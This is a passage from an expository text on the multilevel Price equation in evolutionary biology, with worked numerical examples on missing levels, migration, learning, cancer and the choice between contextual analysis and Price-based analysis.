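Leaving out a level can also lead to disputes about mechanisms. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) examines one such dispute, about yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them. The moths lay eggs in the flowers, and a moth that lays too many damages the flower. The plant aborts flowers dominated by the offspring of these cheats. Some biologists called this partner choice, because the plant directs its resources toward cooperative partners. Others called it partner fidelity feedback, in which an individual that harms its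 long-term partner eventually suffers too. This second group pointed out that the plant also aborts flowers damaged by experimenters, so it may not be responding to cheating itself.

Shou argues that both descriptions are correct, but at different levels. A plant taken as a unit with all its larvae keeps some and loses others, which looks like choice, but a single flower and its larvae live or die together, which is feedback. Shou blames the controversy on trying "to compress a multi-level process into a single-level process." The rule for missing levels suggests how a Price analysis could cause the same confusion. If the analysis left out the flower level, selection among flowers would be included in the covariance among larvae on the same plant. The plant would then seem to discriminate between individual larvae, even if every larva in an aborted flower died regardless of its parents' behavior.

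### Adding imperfect transmission

Suppose two of the 14 offspring of cooperators in the sixteen-organism example become defectors, one from each cooperator in B1. Each of these two parents has three offspring with an average trait of 2/3, so its Δz is −1/3, and multiplying by its fitness of 3 gives −1. The other fourteen organisms contribute nothing, so E(wΔz) is −2/16, or −0.125. The result would be the same if the defectors had other cooperators as parents, because weighting by fitness counts every offspring equally.

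The selection terms use the parents' traits, so they stay the same. The sum is now −0.125 − 0.125 = −0.25, and dividing by 2 gives a change of −0.125, twice the earlier change. There are now 12 cooperators among the 32 offspring, a frequency of 0.375.

If the analyst's records stop at subgroups, the transmission term becomes −0.25, half from offspring that differ from their parents and half from selection among members. Shelton (2013) makes the general point in *An Introduction to the Price Equation* that selection at a lower level can look like biased transmission when viewed from a higher one. In her example, three equally common types with traits of 1, 0.5 and 0 leave 125, 25 and 5 offspring respectively, and the middle type's offspring have an average trait of only 0.2. After division by average fitness, selection contributes 0.387 and transmission −0.048. The transmission term would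 be the same whether the middle type copied itself badly or consisted of smaller units that reproduced at different rates.

### An unknown number of levels

An analyst can trust the total even without knowing how many levels there are. However, each selection term includes the terms of any missing levels between its own level and the next recorded level up. The top term also includes every missing level above it, and the transmission term includes every missing level below the lowest recorded one. A nonzero term therefore means that there is selection at one or more of the levels it includes, but a zero term does not rule out selection at those levels.

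The data limit how large a missing term can be. Let C be the covariance between fitness and trait among all members of a group, and let R be the square root of the product of their variances. If the group has unrecorded subgroups, C is the sum of a term among them and a term within them. Their absolute values cannot add up to more than R, so the term among subgroups must lie between (C − R)/2 and (C + R)/2. In group A, the fitness variance is 0.6875 and the trait variance is 0.1875, so R is about 0.359. With C at 0.0625, the range is from −0.148 to 0.211, and the true value of 0.1875 is near the top. The range includes both positive and negative values unless fitness within the group, plotted against the trait, lies exactly on a straight line. In that case, neither term can have the opposite sign to C, so a reversal is impossible.

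The algebra works for any grouping, so it doesn't determine which levels to include. *The Price Equation* (2015) quotes Sober and Wilson's definition of a group as a set of individuals that influence one another's fitness with respect to a certain trait but not the fitness of those outside. Under this definition, the levels may differ from one trait to another. Shou looks instead for physical or chemical coupling that makes the growth or death of one unit separable from that of similar units. A yucca, its flowers, its cells, their mitochondria and the mitochondrial genomes all meet this criterion, which gives more levels than most analysts would think of including.

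A larger difficulty with a candidate level is that even a meaningless grouping usually gives a nonzero term. One check is to shuffle members among the subgroups of their own group and recalculate the term. Group A's eight members can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways. Across these splits, the covariance between the sets averages about 0.009, and only the actual subgroups reach 0.1875. The same is true of group B, so chance is a poor explanation for this arrangement. But shuffling treats each member's fitness as fixed, so it does not distinguish subgroups that make their members fitter from subgroups in which fitter members happen to live together.

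## How transmission and time link the levels

When an analyst stops the nested expansion above the lowest level, the transmission term includes any selection at lower levels. How much this selection matters depends on what the units pass on to their descendants and how much time the calculation covers.

### Selection at lower levels looks like biased transmission

Write T(h) for the transmission term when level h is the lowest on record. In a hierarchy with L levels,

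T(h) = S(h + 1) + … + S(L) + E(wΔz)

In the sixteen-organism example with imperfect transmission, someone who recorded only the groups would find T(1) = 0.1875 − 0.125 − 0.125 = −0.0625. Transmission at the group level would seem quite accurate, although each of the three terms in the sum is at least twice as large in magnitude as the total.

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank 2011) gives an example from certain yeasts, in which shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones. The shortened genomes can spread inside a cell even though they lower the yeast's fitness. This spread is selection if the mitochondrial genomes are the units, but it looks like faulty copying if the cells are the units, because daughter cells have more of the shortened genomes than their mothers.

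Biologists can use the same formula for both descriptions. In the simplest genetic model, a harmful mutation that arises at rate μ and reduces fitness by s settles at a frequency of about μ/s, which is 1 percent when μ is 0.001 and s is 0.1. Leigh Van Valen applied this formula to asexual species. He assumed that asexual forms repeatedly arise from sexual species because they grow faster in the short term, but that they go extinct more often and form new species less often. If μ is the rate at which sexual lineages produce asexual ones and s is the long-term advantage of sex, the proportion of asexual species is again about μ/s. The formula works whether μ comes from mutation or from selection within lineages, so a good fit does not show which of the two is responsible.

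At the lowest level, the transmission term includes every process the analyst has not separated out as selection. Duthie and Luque (2024), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, illustrate this with three annual plants that bear 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 kilograms of fruit and leave one, one and two offspring. Better soil adds 0.1 kilograms to each offspring's yield. The average yield rises from 1.1 to 1.3 kilograms, half through selection and half through transmission, and the transmission half comes from the soil. As in Shelton's example, selection at an unrecorded level could have produced the same term, so an analyst needs records from that level or knowledge of the mechanism to identify the cause.

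The size of a transmission term also depends on when the analyst measures the trait. The usual selection term uses the parents' trait values. In his 2012 paper, Frank gives an alternative that uses z′, the average trait of each parent's descendants:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers this version because fitness no longer affects the second term, E(Δz). Frank finds both versions useful. If mutation is biased in the same way in every parent, E(Δz) measures the bias directly. But if some individuals are too sick to reproduce and would have transmitted a trait badly, E(Δz) includes a bias that has no effect on the next generation.

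For the twelve altruistic and selfish organisms, the usual version gives +0.111 between groups and −0.069 within them, and the alternative gives +0.120 and −0.078. Both versions add up to +0.042. The −0.078 is the unweighted average that gave the wrong total when added to the usual between-group term. It gives the right total here because the alternative between-group term already includes the effect of the groups' unequal growth.

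### Where the recursion stops

The expansion requires a group's trait to be an average, but many interesting group traits, such as diversity, division of labor or whether the group includes at least one lookout, are not averages.

Suppose diversity is measured as the variance of the trait within a group, and a group has two cooperators with one offspring each and two defectors with three each. If all offspring copy their parents exactly, the variance falls from 1/4 among the parents to 3/16 among the eight offspring. An analyst can write the variance as an average by giving each member a new trait equal to its squared distance from the group mean. But all four parents are 1/2 away from the mean, so their new trait value is 1/4 in every case and its covariance with fitness is zero. The entire fall of 1/16 therefore appears in the transmission term, although selection among members is its only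 cause. The offspring differ from their parents in the new trait because the group mean has moved.

For the lookout, the analyst could assign the group's value, 1 or 0, to every member. The average would be correct, but members of the same group could not differ, so every selection term within groups would be zero. In both cases the algebra still holds, but the terms no longer separate selection within groups from transmission. Stopping at the group level and using other methods to study how the group trait changes is usually clearer. Frank and Godsoe's generalized equation helps if the trait is a known function of an average, such as its reciprocal.

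The substitution also fails if fitness is the number of daughter groups, as in multilevel selection 2. In the earlier case, groups A and B each produce four daughter groups, so there is no selection between them. The average proportion of altruists per group falls from 1/2 to 27/64, or 42 percent, while altruists rise from 50 to 54 percent of all individuals. These figures differ because the first gives each group equal weight and the second gives each individual equal weight.

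The whole fall from 1/2 to 27/64 is in the transmission term, which averages VⱼΔZⱼ, where Vⱼ is the number of daughter groups. The equation for members gives WⱼΔZⱼ, where Wⱼ is the average number of offspring per member, so it must be multiplied by Vⱼ/Wⱼ before it is substituted into the transmission term. This factor is 3/4 for A and 3/2 for B. The conversion works only because all the daughters of a given group are the same size. If they weren't, the average over daughter groups could differ from the average over offspring, in which case the equation for members would give the wrong ΔZⱼ.

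### Migration between groups

Offspring count toward their parents' group wherever they live, so migration after birth does not change any term for the current generation. If an offspring has parents in two groups, each parent is credited with a fraction of it.

Migration does affect the next generation, by reducing the variance between groups. If the 48 offspring in the altruism example stay where they were born, 46 percent of the variance in altruism lies between the two groups. If instead half the offspring of each group leave, mix and fill the vacant places at random, each group's average moves halfway toward the population average, apart from chance differences. This cuts the variance between groups to a quarter. The total variance doesn't change, so only 12 percent of it lies between groups.

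When the slopes are 4 between groups and −2 within them, as they were for the parents, altruists increase only if more than a third of the variance lies between groups. If the slopes stayed the same, altruism would therefore spread in the next generation without the migration but decline with it.

Frank works out the long-run consequences in a model of competition within groups. Let z be an individual's competitiveness, zⱼ the average in its group and r the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. Fitness is

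w = (z/zⱼ)(1 − zⱼ)

An individual's fitness is its share of the group's output multiplied by that output. The share grows with the individual's own competitiveness, so selection within groups favors competing harder. The output shrinks as the group becomes more competitive, so selection between groups favors restraint. The two balance when competitiveness is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the variance that lies between groups. If r is 1/4, competitiveness settles at 3/4 and groups produce only a quarter of what they could.

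Frank compared this prediction with a computer simulation of primitive cells, each containing several competing chromosomes. New cells received a random sample of their parent's chromosomes. The simulated populations closely matched the formula when he measured r directly. With more chromosomes per cell, random sampling produced smaller differences between cells, so r fell and the chromosomes became more competitive. Mutations that were more frequent or had larger effects also lowered r. The match is good evidence that the formula works in this model, but the simulation used the same fitness function as the formula, so the match does not show that real cells follow it.

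### Newcomers without recorded parents

So far, every descendant has had a recorded parent, but an immigrant from outside the population has none. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, give an equation that allows any pattern of connections between ancestors and descendants, with the Price equation as a special case. Frank (2012) explains that they specify the number of connections between each ancestor and each descendant, so a descendant can have several connections or none.

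Frank also gives a simpler version. Let p be the fraction of the new population that has no recorded parents, and let z̄* be the average trait of these newcomers. Then

Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄ + p(z̄* − z̄)

Suppose twelve selfish immigrants join the 48 offspring in the altruism example. They make up one-fifth of the new population and have an average trait of zero. The average trait in the population changes by 4/5 × 1/24 + 1/5 × (0 − 1/2), or −1/15. Altruists fall from 50 to 43 percent of the population, even though the selection terms sum to a positive number.

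In a nested equation, the factor 1 − p multiplies every selection term as well as the transmission term. The extra term belongs to no level, because the newcomers have no recorded ancestors whose fitness could explain their number. If the immigrants came from a neighboring group, an analyst could extend the records to include that group and its members, and the newcomers would count as ordinary descendants. This is impossible for some newcomers, such as the ideas and behaviors Frank mentions that arise from scratch.

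An offspring that emigrates from the recorded population is not counted among the descendants, so its parent's fitness is one lower. If defectors' offspring emigrate more often than cooperators' offspring, the covariance will favor cooperation even if both types reproduce equally. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* points out that immigration and emigration may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, so we cannot assume that their effects cancel.

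Frank describes an application by Fox and Kerr that has both kinds of missing link. They compare the species at two sites as if the second site had descended from the first. Species found only at the second site have no ancestors, and those found only at the first have no descendants. This lets Fox and Kerr separate the effects of gaining and losing species from changes in how well the shared species function.

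### Change that units pass on or discard

Migrants carry lower-level change from one group to another, but some lower-level change never reaches the next generation. Frank's 2025 paper distinguishes heritable from nonheritable learning on this basis. In heritable learning, a unit passes on what it has learned. In nonheritable learning, what a unit has learned affects its success, but it passes on only the values it started with.

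Suppose two individuals inherit skills of 2 and 4. During their lives, they improve to 3 and 6, and each leaves a number of offspring equal to its final skill. If the offspring inherit only the starting values, their average is (3 × 2 + 6 × 4)/9, or 3.33, compared with the parents' starting average of 3. Selection accounts for the whole rise of 0.33. If the offspring inherit the final values, their average is 5, a rise of 2. Selection still contributes 0.33, and the transmission term contributes the other 1.67.

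Learning can affect evolution even when offspring don't inherit what was learned, because it changes who reproduces. Frank explains this with a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 zeros and ones, and only one string, the target, succeeds. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and a near miss does no better than a string that is completely wrong. If each individual can change its string at random several times during its life, those that find the target leave more offspring, but the offspring inherit the original string. Strings that start closer to the target are more likely to reach it, so selection now favors inheriting a closer string. James Mark Baldwin was perhaps the first to recognize that learning can speed up evolution in this way.

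In a Price equation for individuals, discarded learning affects w but not Δz. An analyst therefore needs no extra level for it, although explaining why some individuals have higher fitness may require studying the learning. Heritable learning changes Δz, and the analyst can expand the transmission term if the learning occurs through selection among smaller units. Frank's paper classifies several AI training methods with inner and outer loops in the same way.

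Cancer is a biological example of change that is usually discarded. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, describe tumors as the result of natural selection among cells. Mutations spread through the tissue when they help cells divide and survive, often at the expense of the organism. But the organism's offspring generally do not inherit its cancer cells, so Laplane and colleagues conclude that selection on cells and organisms in cancer is not multilevel selection in Price's sense, which requires the results of selection at both levels to reach the next generation.

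The nested equation gives the same answer if organisms are the groups, cells are the members and the interval runs from one generation of organisms to the next. A body cell has no descendants in the next generation, however many times it divides, so all body cells have a fitness of zero and the covariance among them is also zero. A tumor can still reduce the number of offspring an organism has, which contributes to selection among organisms if they inherit different levels of protection against cancer. This effect need not be small, since Laplane and colleagues report that 5.9 percent of women and 3.5 percent of men in the United States developed cancer before age 50 in 2017 to 2019.

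If the interval is instead a few months of one patient's life, the cells do have descendants, and selection among them may be strong. The nested equation would include that selection in full.

The effects of selection within an organism can sometimes outlast that organism. Tasmanian devils and dogs have cancers whose cells spread from one animal to another, so a successful cell can leave descendants in a new body. Mutant mitochondria can also outcompete others within a cell and pass to offspring through the egg. Laplane and colleagues note that most organisms begin life as a single cell, which keeps tumors and most damaged mitochondria out of the next generation. Most highly integrated insect colonies likewise start with a single mated queen, which makes it hard for workers that lay their own eggs to get their descendants into new colonies.

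Parasites can fall between these cases. During a long infection, selection may favor strains that grow faster and harm the host more. Frank, following Levin and Bull, points out that if these strains rarely infect new hosts, they evolve repeatedly inside hosts but have little effect on the parasite population as a whole. If they often infect new hosts, each infection adds to the population's virulence. This effect depends on how many of the transmitted parasites come from late in the infection.

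### Force, metric and bias at two levels

In his 2025 paper, Frank rewrites the Price equation as a general law of learning and selection. Its main parts are a force f, a metric M and a bias b. For a single trait, the force is the slope of fitness on the trait and the metric is the variance, so Mf is the ordinary selection term. The bias is the transmission term. Frank also allows for random noise with an average of zero, but leaves it out of the two-level version. With average fitness set to one, and using 0 for comparisons between groups and j for quantities within group j, his two-level formula is

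Δz̄ = M₀f₀ + b₀ + E(Mⱼfⱼ + bⱼ)

The bias in group j is the sum of b₀, which is the same in every group, and bⱼ, which is whatever remains in that group. Despite its position in the formula, b₀ is not selection between groups. Only the sum of the two parts affects the total change, so the total doesn't determine how to divide them.

For the twelve altruistic and selfish organisms, there is no bias, and dividing fitness by its average of 4 turns the slopes into forces of 1 and −1/2. With the variances as metrics, the change is 1/9 × 1 + 5/36 × (−1/2) = 1/24, as before. The formula can also combine the two levels into one, with a total metric of 1/9 + 5/36 = 1/4. The two forces, which have opposite signs, are then replaced by a single positive force of 1/24 ÷ 1/4 = 1/6.

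When there are several traits, M is a table of their variances and covariances, and f is a list of slopes, each calculated with the other traits held constant. Selection on one trait can then shift another that varies with it. The covariances can differ between levels. For example, two traits might be correlated across group averages but unrelated among the members of any one group. Selection on one trait would then shift the other when it acts between groups, but not when it acts within them.

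Frank extends the formula to cases in which change within groups is faster than change between them. If a group goes through K updates for every update between groups, its total change is

WⱼΔZⱼ = Σ(Mⱼₖfⱼₖ + bⱼₖ)

where k counts the updates from 1 to K, and bⱼₖ includes both parts of the bias. An analyst could calculate the left-hand side from the initial and final values alone. Frank considers the explicit sum a better guide for real algorithms, because noise and other factors may enter at every update. The sum also keeps a record of changes that later reverse, which a comparison of the first and last values would miss.

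### How the length of the interval changes the terms

The Price equation does not specify how much time passes between parents and descendants. Duthie and Luque allow a time step of any length and define fitness as the number of births minus deaths, plus one. A parent that survives therefore counts as one of its own descendants. If it grows or learns during that step, the change is part of the transmission term even if it has no offspring.

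The total change over a period is the same however the analyst divides the period, but the division can change the terms for each level. Suppose group A starts with one cooperator and one defector, and group B with two defectors. In each of two generations, A's defectors have a fitness of 2 and everyone else has a fitness of 1. All offspring stay in their group and copy their parents. Group A has one cooperator and two defectors after one generation, and one cooperator and four defectors after two. Group B still has two defectors.

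The proportion of cooperators falls from 1/4 to 1/5 and then to 1/7. Each figure in the table is a Price term divided by average fitness:

| Calculation | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step over both generations | +0.107 | −0.214 | −0.107 |
| First generation | +0.050 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Second generation | +0.038 | −0.095 | −0.057 |
| Sum of the two generations | +0.088 | −0.195 | −0.107 |

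Group B never has cooperators, so the between-group term is the increase in A's share of the population times the proportion of cooperators in A. That share rises from 1/2 to 3/5 and then to 5/7. The one-step calculation multiplies the whole increase, 3/14, by the original proportion of 1/2. The generation-by-generation calculation uses 1/2 for the first increase but 1/3 for the second, because defectors have become more common in A by then. The difference between the two results, 0.019, is the increase in A's share in the second generation (4/35) times the fall in its proportion of cooperators in the first (1/6).

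The gap widens if the same fitness values continue for ten generations. Treating all ten generations as a single step gives +0.249 between groups and −0.498 within them, while adding up the ten separate steps gives +0.121 and −0.370. Both calculations use the same births and total −0.249, but the single step gives about twice as much selection between groups.

Analyzing the whole period in one step and analyzing each generation in a separate step both give exact answers. The single step measures how much the original groups contributed to the final population, given their original composition. Separate steps update the composition every generation, so they suit questions about how selection proceeds over time, but they require records for every generation.

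Frank's sum over fast updates is a third way to divide the change. In the two-generation example, suppose selection within groups updates twice for each update between groups. The between-group term stays at +0.107, as in a single step, but the within-group term of −0.214 splits into −0.119 for the first generation and −0.095 for the second.

To get these numbers, the analyst must put both updates on the same scale. The covariance within group A is −1/4 in the first generation and −2/9 in the second. Dividing each covariance by the group's average fitness in that generation, 3/2 and then 5/3, gives the change in its proportion of cooperators, −1/6 and then −2/15. Multiplying each change by the group's fitness over both generations, 5/2, and adding the results gives the correct value of WⱼΔZⱼ, −3/4. Adding the original covariances would give −17/36, which is too small in magnitude.

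Sometimes the life cycle suggests a natural interval. In the experiment by Chuang et al., one interval could cover the whole period before the researchers pooled the bacterial cultures. If groups dissolve and re-form every generation, an interval longer than one generation would attribute later change to groups that no longer exist. *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene* uses a much longer interval, treating billions of microbial generations as a single step. Its Price equation separates the birth and death of whole populations of a gene from the evolution within them.

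The time available can also change the outcome of evolution. Frank notes that if groups cannot grow beyond a certain size, selection within groups has more influence when it acts for more rounds between each round of selection among groups. In his model of microbial colonies, each colony starts with genetically identical cells, and mutations then produce cells that take up resources faster but use them less efficiently. These mutants have more time to spread and send out migrants in a long-lived colony. But a short-lived colony does best by growing fast before it disappears, so selection between colonies can also favor wasteful growth. A longer colony life therefore strengthens selection for waste within colonies but weakens it between them.

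## What the terms say about the causes of selection

A selection term in the nested Price equation measures how fitness and a trait vary together at one level, but does not show why. A group with a high average trait value may grow fast because the group benefits its members, or because it happens to contain members who would have done just as well in any other group.

### By-products that climb the hierarchy

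Suppose the sixteen organisms in the worked example stay in the same two groups and four subgroups, but every defector now has two offspring and every cooperator has three. Fitness then depends only on an organism's own trait, and cooperating raises it by 1.

The Price equation still gives a term for every level: 0.125 among members, 0.0625 among subgroups and 0.0625 among groups. Subgroup A1 has an average fitness of 3 because it contains only cooperators, while A2, with two of each type, averages 2.5. Group A averages 2.75 and group B 2.25. The subgroup and group terms therefore make up half of the total of 0.25, although no subgroup or group affects any member's fitness.

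Okasha calls a term like this a cross-level by-product, a selection term at one level that arises only from effects acting at another. Its size depends on how the members are sorted. Each Price term is a slope times a variance, and here the slope is 1 at every level, so the terms equal the trait variances. If all eight cooperators lived in group A, the among-group term would be the full 0.25.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, retells an extreme case from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which every group contains individuals of a single height and an individual's fitness depends only on its own height. The Price equation then places all selection among groups. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the example of deer herds that an observer marked off arbitrarily. Herds of fast deer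 outgrow herds of slow deer, even if a deer gains nothing from the speed of its companions. Shelton and Michod call such herds pseudo-groups.

By-products can arise at any level below the top. If belonging to a certain subgroup helps its members, it also raises the average fitness of the surrounding group. With three levels, the group term can therefore contain by-products from both members and subgroups.

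### Contextual analysis with three levels

Contextual analysis tries to remove by-products by estimating how much each level contributes to a member's fitness. Heisler and Damuth brought the method from the social sciences to the study of selection in 1987. It uses a regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts fitness from several quantities at once. Each slope in the formula gives the change in fitness that goes with one quantity when the others stay constant. For three levels, the quantities are a member's own trait, the average trait of its subgroup and the average trait of its group:

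wᵢⱼₖ = b₀ + b₁zᵢⱼₖ + b₂zᵢⱼ + b₃zᵢ + error

Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with all three predictors, so the errors drop out of every selection term below. Let V₁ be the trait variance among members of the same subgroup, V₂ the variance among subgroups of the same group, and V₃ the variance among groups.

Thies (2022), in *Causal models of multilevel selection*, sets out the terms for two levels, and the same steps work for three. To get the Price terms, compare units at each level in turn:

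- Members of one subgroup share both averages, so they differ only through their own trait. The term is b₁V₁.
- The average of the members' own traits is the subgroup's average trait, so a subgroup's average fitness changes with that average at a slope of b₁ + b₂. The term is (b₁ + b₂)V₂.
- Among groups, all three slopes add up for the same reason. The term is (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)V₃.

Contextual analysis instead takes the covariance of each predictor with the members' own traits. A member's own trait has a variance of V₁ + V₂ + V₃ in the whole population. The covariance between subgroup averages and members' traits is V₂ + V₃, and between group averages and members' traits it is V₃. This gives

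Cov(w, z) = b₁(V₁ + V₂ + V₃) + b₂(V₂ + V₃) + b₃V₃

In the worked example, V₁ is 0.125 and the other two variances are 0.0625. The regression fits the original fitness values exactly, with an intercept of 3.5 and slopes of −1, 4 and −6. For example, the formula gives a cooperator in A2 a fitness of 3.5 − 1 + 4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.75 = 0, which is the number of offspring it had.

The table divides each contribution by level. Its rows add up to the contextual terms and its columns to the Price terms.

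| Source of the effect | Among members | Among subgroups | Among groups | Contextual term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trait (slope −1) | −0.125 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.25 |
| Subgroup average (slope 4) | | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Group average (slope −6) | | | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Price term | −0.125 | +0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.125 |

If the regression describes the causes correctly, the Price term for groups is only half the size of the groups' real effect. The subgroups contribute +0.25 to the term and the members contribute −0.0625, which together cancel the other half. If groups had no effect, b₃ would be zero and the Price term for groups would be +0.1875, the same magnitude as now but with the opposite sign. All of it would then be a by-product of the effects of subgroups and members.

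The two methods use the same information. In the Price equation, the slopes of fitness on trait are −1 among members, 3 among subgroups and −3 among groups. The contextual slopes above the member level are the differences between successive Price slopes, 3 − (−1) = 4 for subgroups and −3 − 3 = −6 for groups. An analyst with one set of terms and the three variances can calculate the other set, so better measurements of trait and fitness will never favor one method over the other.

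### Soft selection

The two methods disagree because they define group selection differently. Shelton and Michod quote Sober's summary, in which group selection under the contextual approach means that the kind of group an individual is in affects that individual's fitness, while under the Price approach it means that groups vary in fitness.

The main difficulty for contextual analysis is soft selection, in which every group produces the same number of offspring and the members compete for shares. Suppose each subgroup of four always has eight offspring, and a member's expected number is 2 + zᵢⱼₖ − zᵢⱼ, where z is now competitive ability. The Price terms are 0.125 among members and zero at both higher levels. The contextual terms are 0.25 for the member's own trait, −0.125 for the subgroup average and zero for the group average. Contextual analysis therefore shows selection against competitive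 subgroups, although all subgroups are equally productive, because a member does worse among strong rivals and this is included in the regression as an effect of the subgroup.

Most writers think that soft selection involves no group selection, and Okasha considers it almost an axiom that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level. But in 1992 Goodnight and colleagues counted soft selection as group selection because an individual's fitness depends on which group it is in.

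With three levels, the Price equation and contextual analysis can both misattribute selection in the same population. Suppose that members compete across their whole group, so that fitness is 2 + zᵢⱼₖ − zᵢ, each group has a fixed output, and subgroups have no effect. The Price terms for members, subgroups and groups are 0.125, 0.0625 and 0, and the contextual terms are 0.25, 0 and −0.0625. The natural answer is a single term of 0.1875 for competition among members. The Price equation assigns a third of this to subgroups, while contextual analysis overstates it and then subtracts the excess as selection among groups.

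### Okasha's verdict and the replies

In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha examined the problem cases for both methods and judged contextual analysis "on balance preferable." He still thought the Price equation was better for soft selection and for cases where the levels are genes and organisms rather than organisms and groups.

One of his examples has two versions of a gene, A and B, which pair up in organisms. An AA organism produces four gametes (eggs or sperm), an AB organism three and a BB organism two. Meiosis is unfair in AB organisms, so two of their three gametes carry A. Each A copy therefore leaves two descendants and each B copy leaves one, whatever its partner. Because of this, contextual analysis gives the organism's makeup a regression slope of zero and finds no selection among organisms, even though AA organisms produce twice as many gametes as BB organisms.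 The Price equation, by contrast, finds selection both among organisms and within them.

A trait with no social effects would produce the same fitness values. If A and B were types of deer that happened to stand in pairs, almost everyone would accept the contextual result and call the difference between pairs a by-product. Here most people would reject it because they know that organisms produce gametes as wholes, a fact that is not in the records of trait and fitness.

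Defenders of contextual analysis have answered some of Okasha's objections. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that the method's problem cases can be resolved and presents new problem cases for the Price approach. He thinks the Price approach suits multilevel selection 2, which counts daughter groups, but not multilevel selection 1. He concludes that in some cases there is no determinate answer to how much of the total effect was due to group selection.

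Sober and Wilson defended the Price approach by requiring, in the definition quoted earlier, that members of a group influence one another's fitness. This excludes the arbitrary herds, but Okasha objected that it creates a sudden jump. If deer in a fast herd gain even a tiny benefit from their companions, the herd becomes a group and the entire difference between herds counts as group selection, even though nearly all of it is still due to the speed of individual deer. McLoone (2015), in *Some Criticism of the Contextual Approach, and a Few Proposals*, finds a further paradox in Sober and Wilson's version, which he calls the vanishing selection problem. He also thinks contextual analysis has more troublesome consequences than its critics usually mention, and proposes a separate account of group selection to handle the counterexamples to both approaches.

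Okasha also noticed that contextual analysis partly counts a member as its own social environment, because the group's average includes the member whose fitness the regression explains. The neighbor approach leaves that member out of the average. For the sixteen organisms, the predictors become a member's own trait, the average trait of its three subgroup mates and the average trait of the other subgroup in its group. The slopes are −0.75, 0.75 and −3, and the fit is again exact.

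The selection terms are then −0.1875 for a member's own trait, +0.0625 for its subgroup mates and zero for the other subgroup. The last term is zero despite its steep slope because, in this population, a member's own trait is uncorrelated with the other subgroup's average. The highest-level term is −0.1875 in the Price equation, −0.375 in contextual analysis and zero in the neighbor approach, and each method's terms add up to the correct total.

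### Two methods as two causal models

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that no general rule can determine whether contextual analysis or the Price equation is the right method, because each assumes a different causal process. In contextual analysis, a member's trait adds a fixed amount to its fitness, whatever group it is in. In the Price equation, the trait affects how well a member does relative to its group mates, so the individual effects sum to zero within each group. Both methods also add an effect that is the same for all members of a group.

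Thies describes the difference in terms of arenas, the populations in which units compete. For individual selection, the arena is the group in the Price equation and the whole population in contextual analysis.

With a third level, members may compete within their subgroup, within their group or across the population. Subgroups may compete within their group or across the population, and groups compete only across the population. These options combine into six causal models. The Price equation assumes the smallest arena for every unit and contextual analysis assumes the largest, so the other four models are mixtures. The case of members competing across their whole group belongs to one of these mixtures, and neither standard method described it correctly.

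For the original fitness values, a model in which both members and subgroups compete across their group gives −0.1875 for members, +0.25 for subgroups and −0.1875 for groups. All six models fit those values perfectly.

Thies and Watson apply their argument to water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males obtain more matings, but females leave patches where the males are too aggressive, so every male there has fewer chances to mate. Eldakar and colleagues measured both effects in 2010 with contextual analysis, which they chose in order to control for by-products. Thies and Watson reply that contextual analysis controls for by-products only if a male's own aggression has an absolute effect. They think it may be more plausible that the females remaining on a patch are a shared resource, which the males divide according to their competitive ability. In that case,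 the Price equation would be the right method.

They conclude that only an experiment can decide between the two models. Moving males between patches would not be enough, because under their assumptions both models predict the same total fitness for any combination of own and average aggression. The experiment has to act on one of the two causal pathways. For example, a researcher could keep the number of females on a patch fixed and replace some of the males with more aggressive ones. If the remaining males then mated less, that would favor the competitive model.

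The argument assumes that individual and group effects on fitness add together, which Thies and Watson acknowledge is a simplification. A nonlinear fitness function would make the choice harder, since the analyst would also have to decide how the effects combine, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption.

### What members would achieve alone

Shelton and Michod isolate the effect of a group by asking how its members would do without it. They call the result counterfactual fitness and write it Ω. With perfect transmission, their equation amounts to

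w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Ω, z) + Cov(w − Ω, z)

The first term is the selection that would occur if every member lived alone. The second is the further selection that depends on living in groups.

Shelton and Michod developed the method for volvocine algae, a family of green algae that ranges from single cells to large colonies. They treat each of the simplest colonies as uniform because its cells all descend from one recent ancestor. Contextual analysis then fails, because a cell's trait always equals its colony's average and the regression cannot separate their effects. The Price equation assigns all the selection to colonies, since no colony contains variation.

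Shelton and Michod's model follows the share of resources that a cell devotes to growth. Devoting more makes a cell grow faster but also more likely to die, so a solitary cell does best with an intermediate share. In a colony, the number of cells also affects how many die. Shelton and Michod could make this effect as small as they liked. As it shrinks toward zero, actual fitness gets closer to counterfactual fitness, and the group-dependent term disappears without the sudden jump that occurs in Sober and Wilson's approach.

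One analysis concludes that at least three kinds of selection can operate when there are two levels: selection that depends on the group, selection among members of the same group, and "global individual selection," which would occur even without groups. Global individual selection can be strong even when there is no variation within groups, as in the algae.

As multicellularity evolves, cells become better at living in the group and worse at living alone. Their counterfactual fitness, which is the fitness they would have alone, can therefore fall to nearly zero while the colony thrives. Godfrey-Smith and Bourrat had objected to the claim that cells lose their fitness in this transition, because the cells of a thriving colony do reproduce. Shelton and Michod answer that the claim was always about counterfactual fitness.

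A third level requires one more measurement. Let Ω₁ be a member's fitness alone, and Ω₂ its fitness in its own subgroup when that subgroup is cut off from the rest of the group. Then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Ω₁, z) + Cov(Ω₂ − Ω₁, z) + Cov(w − Ω₂, z)

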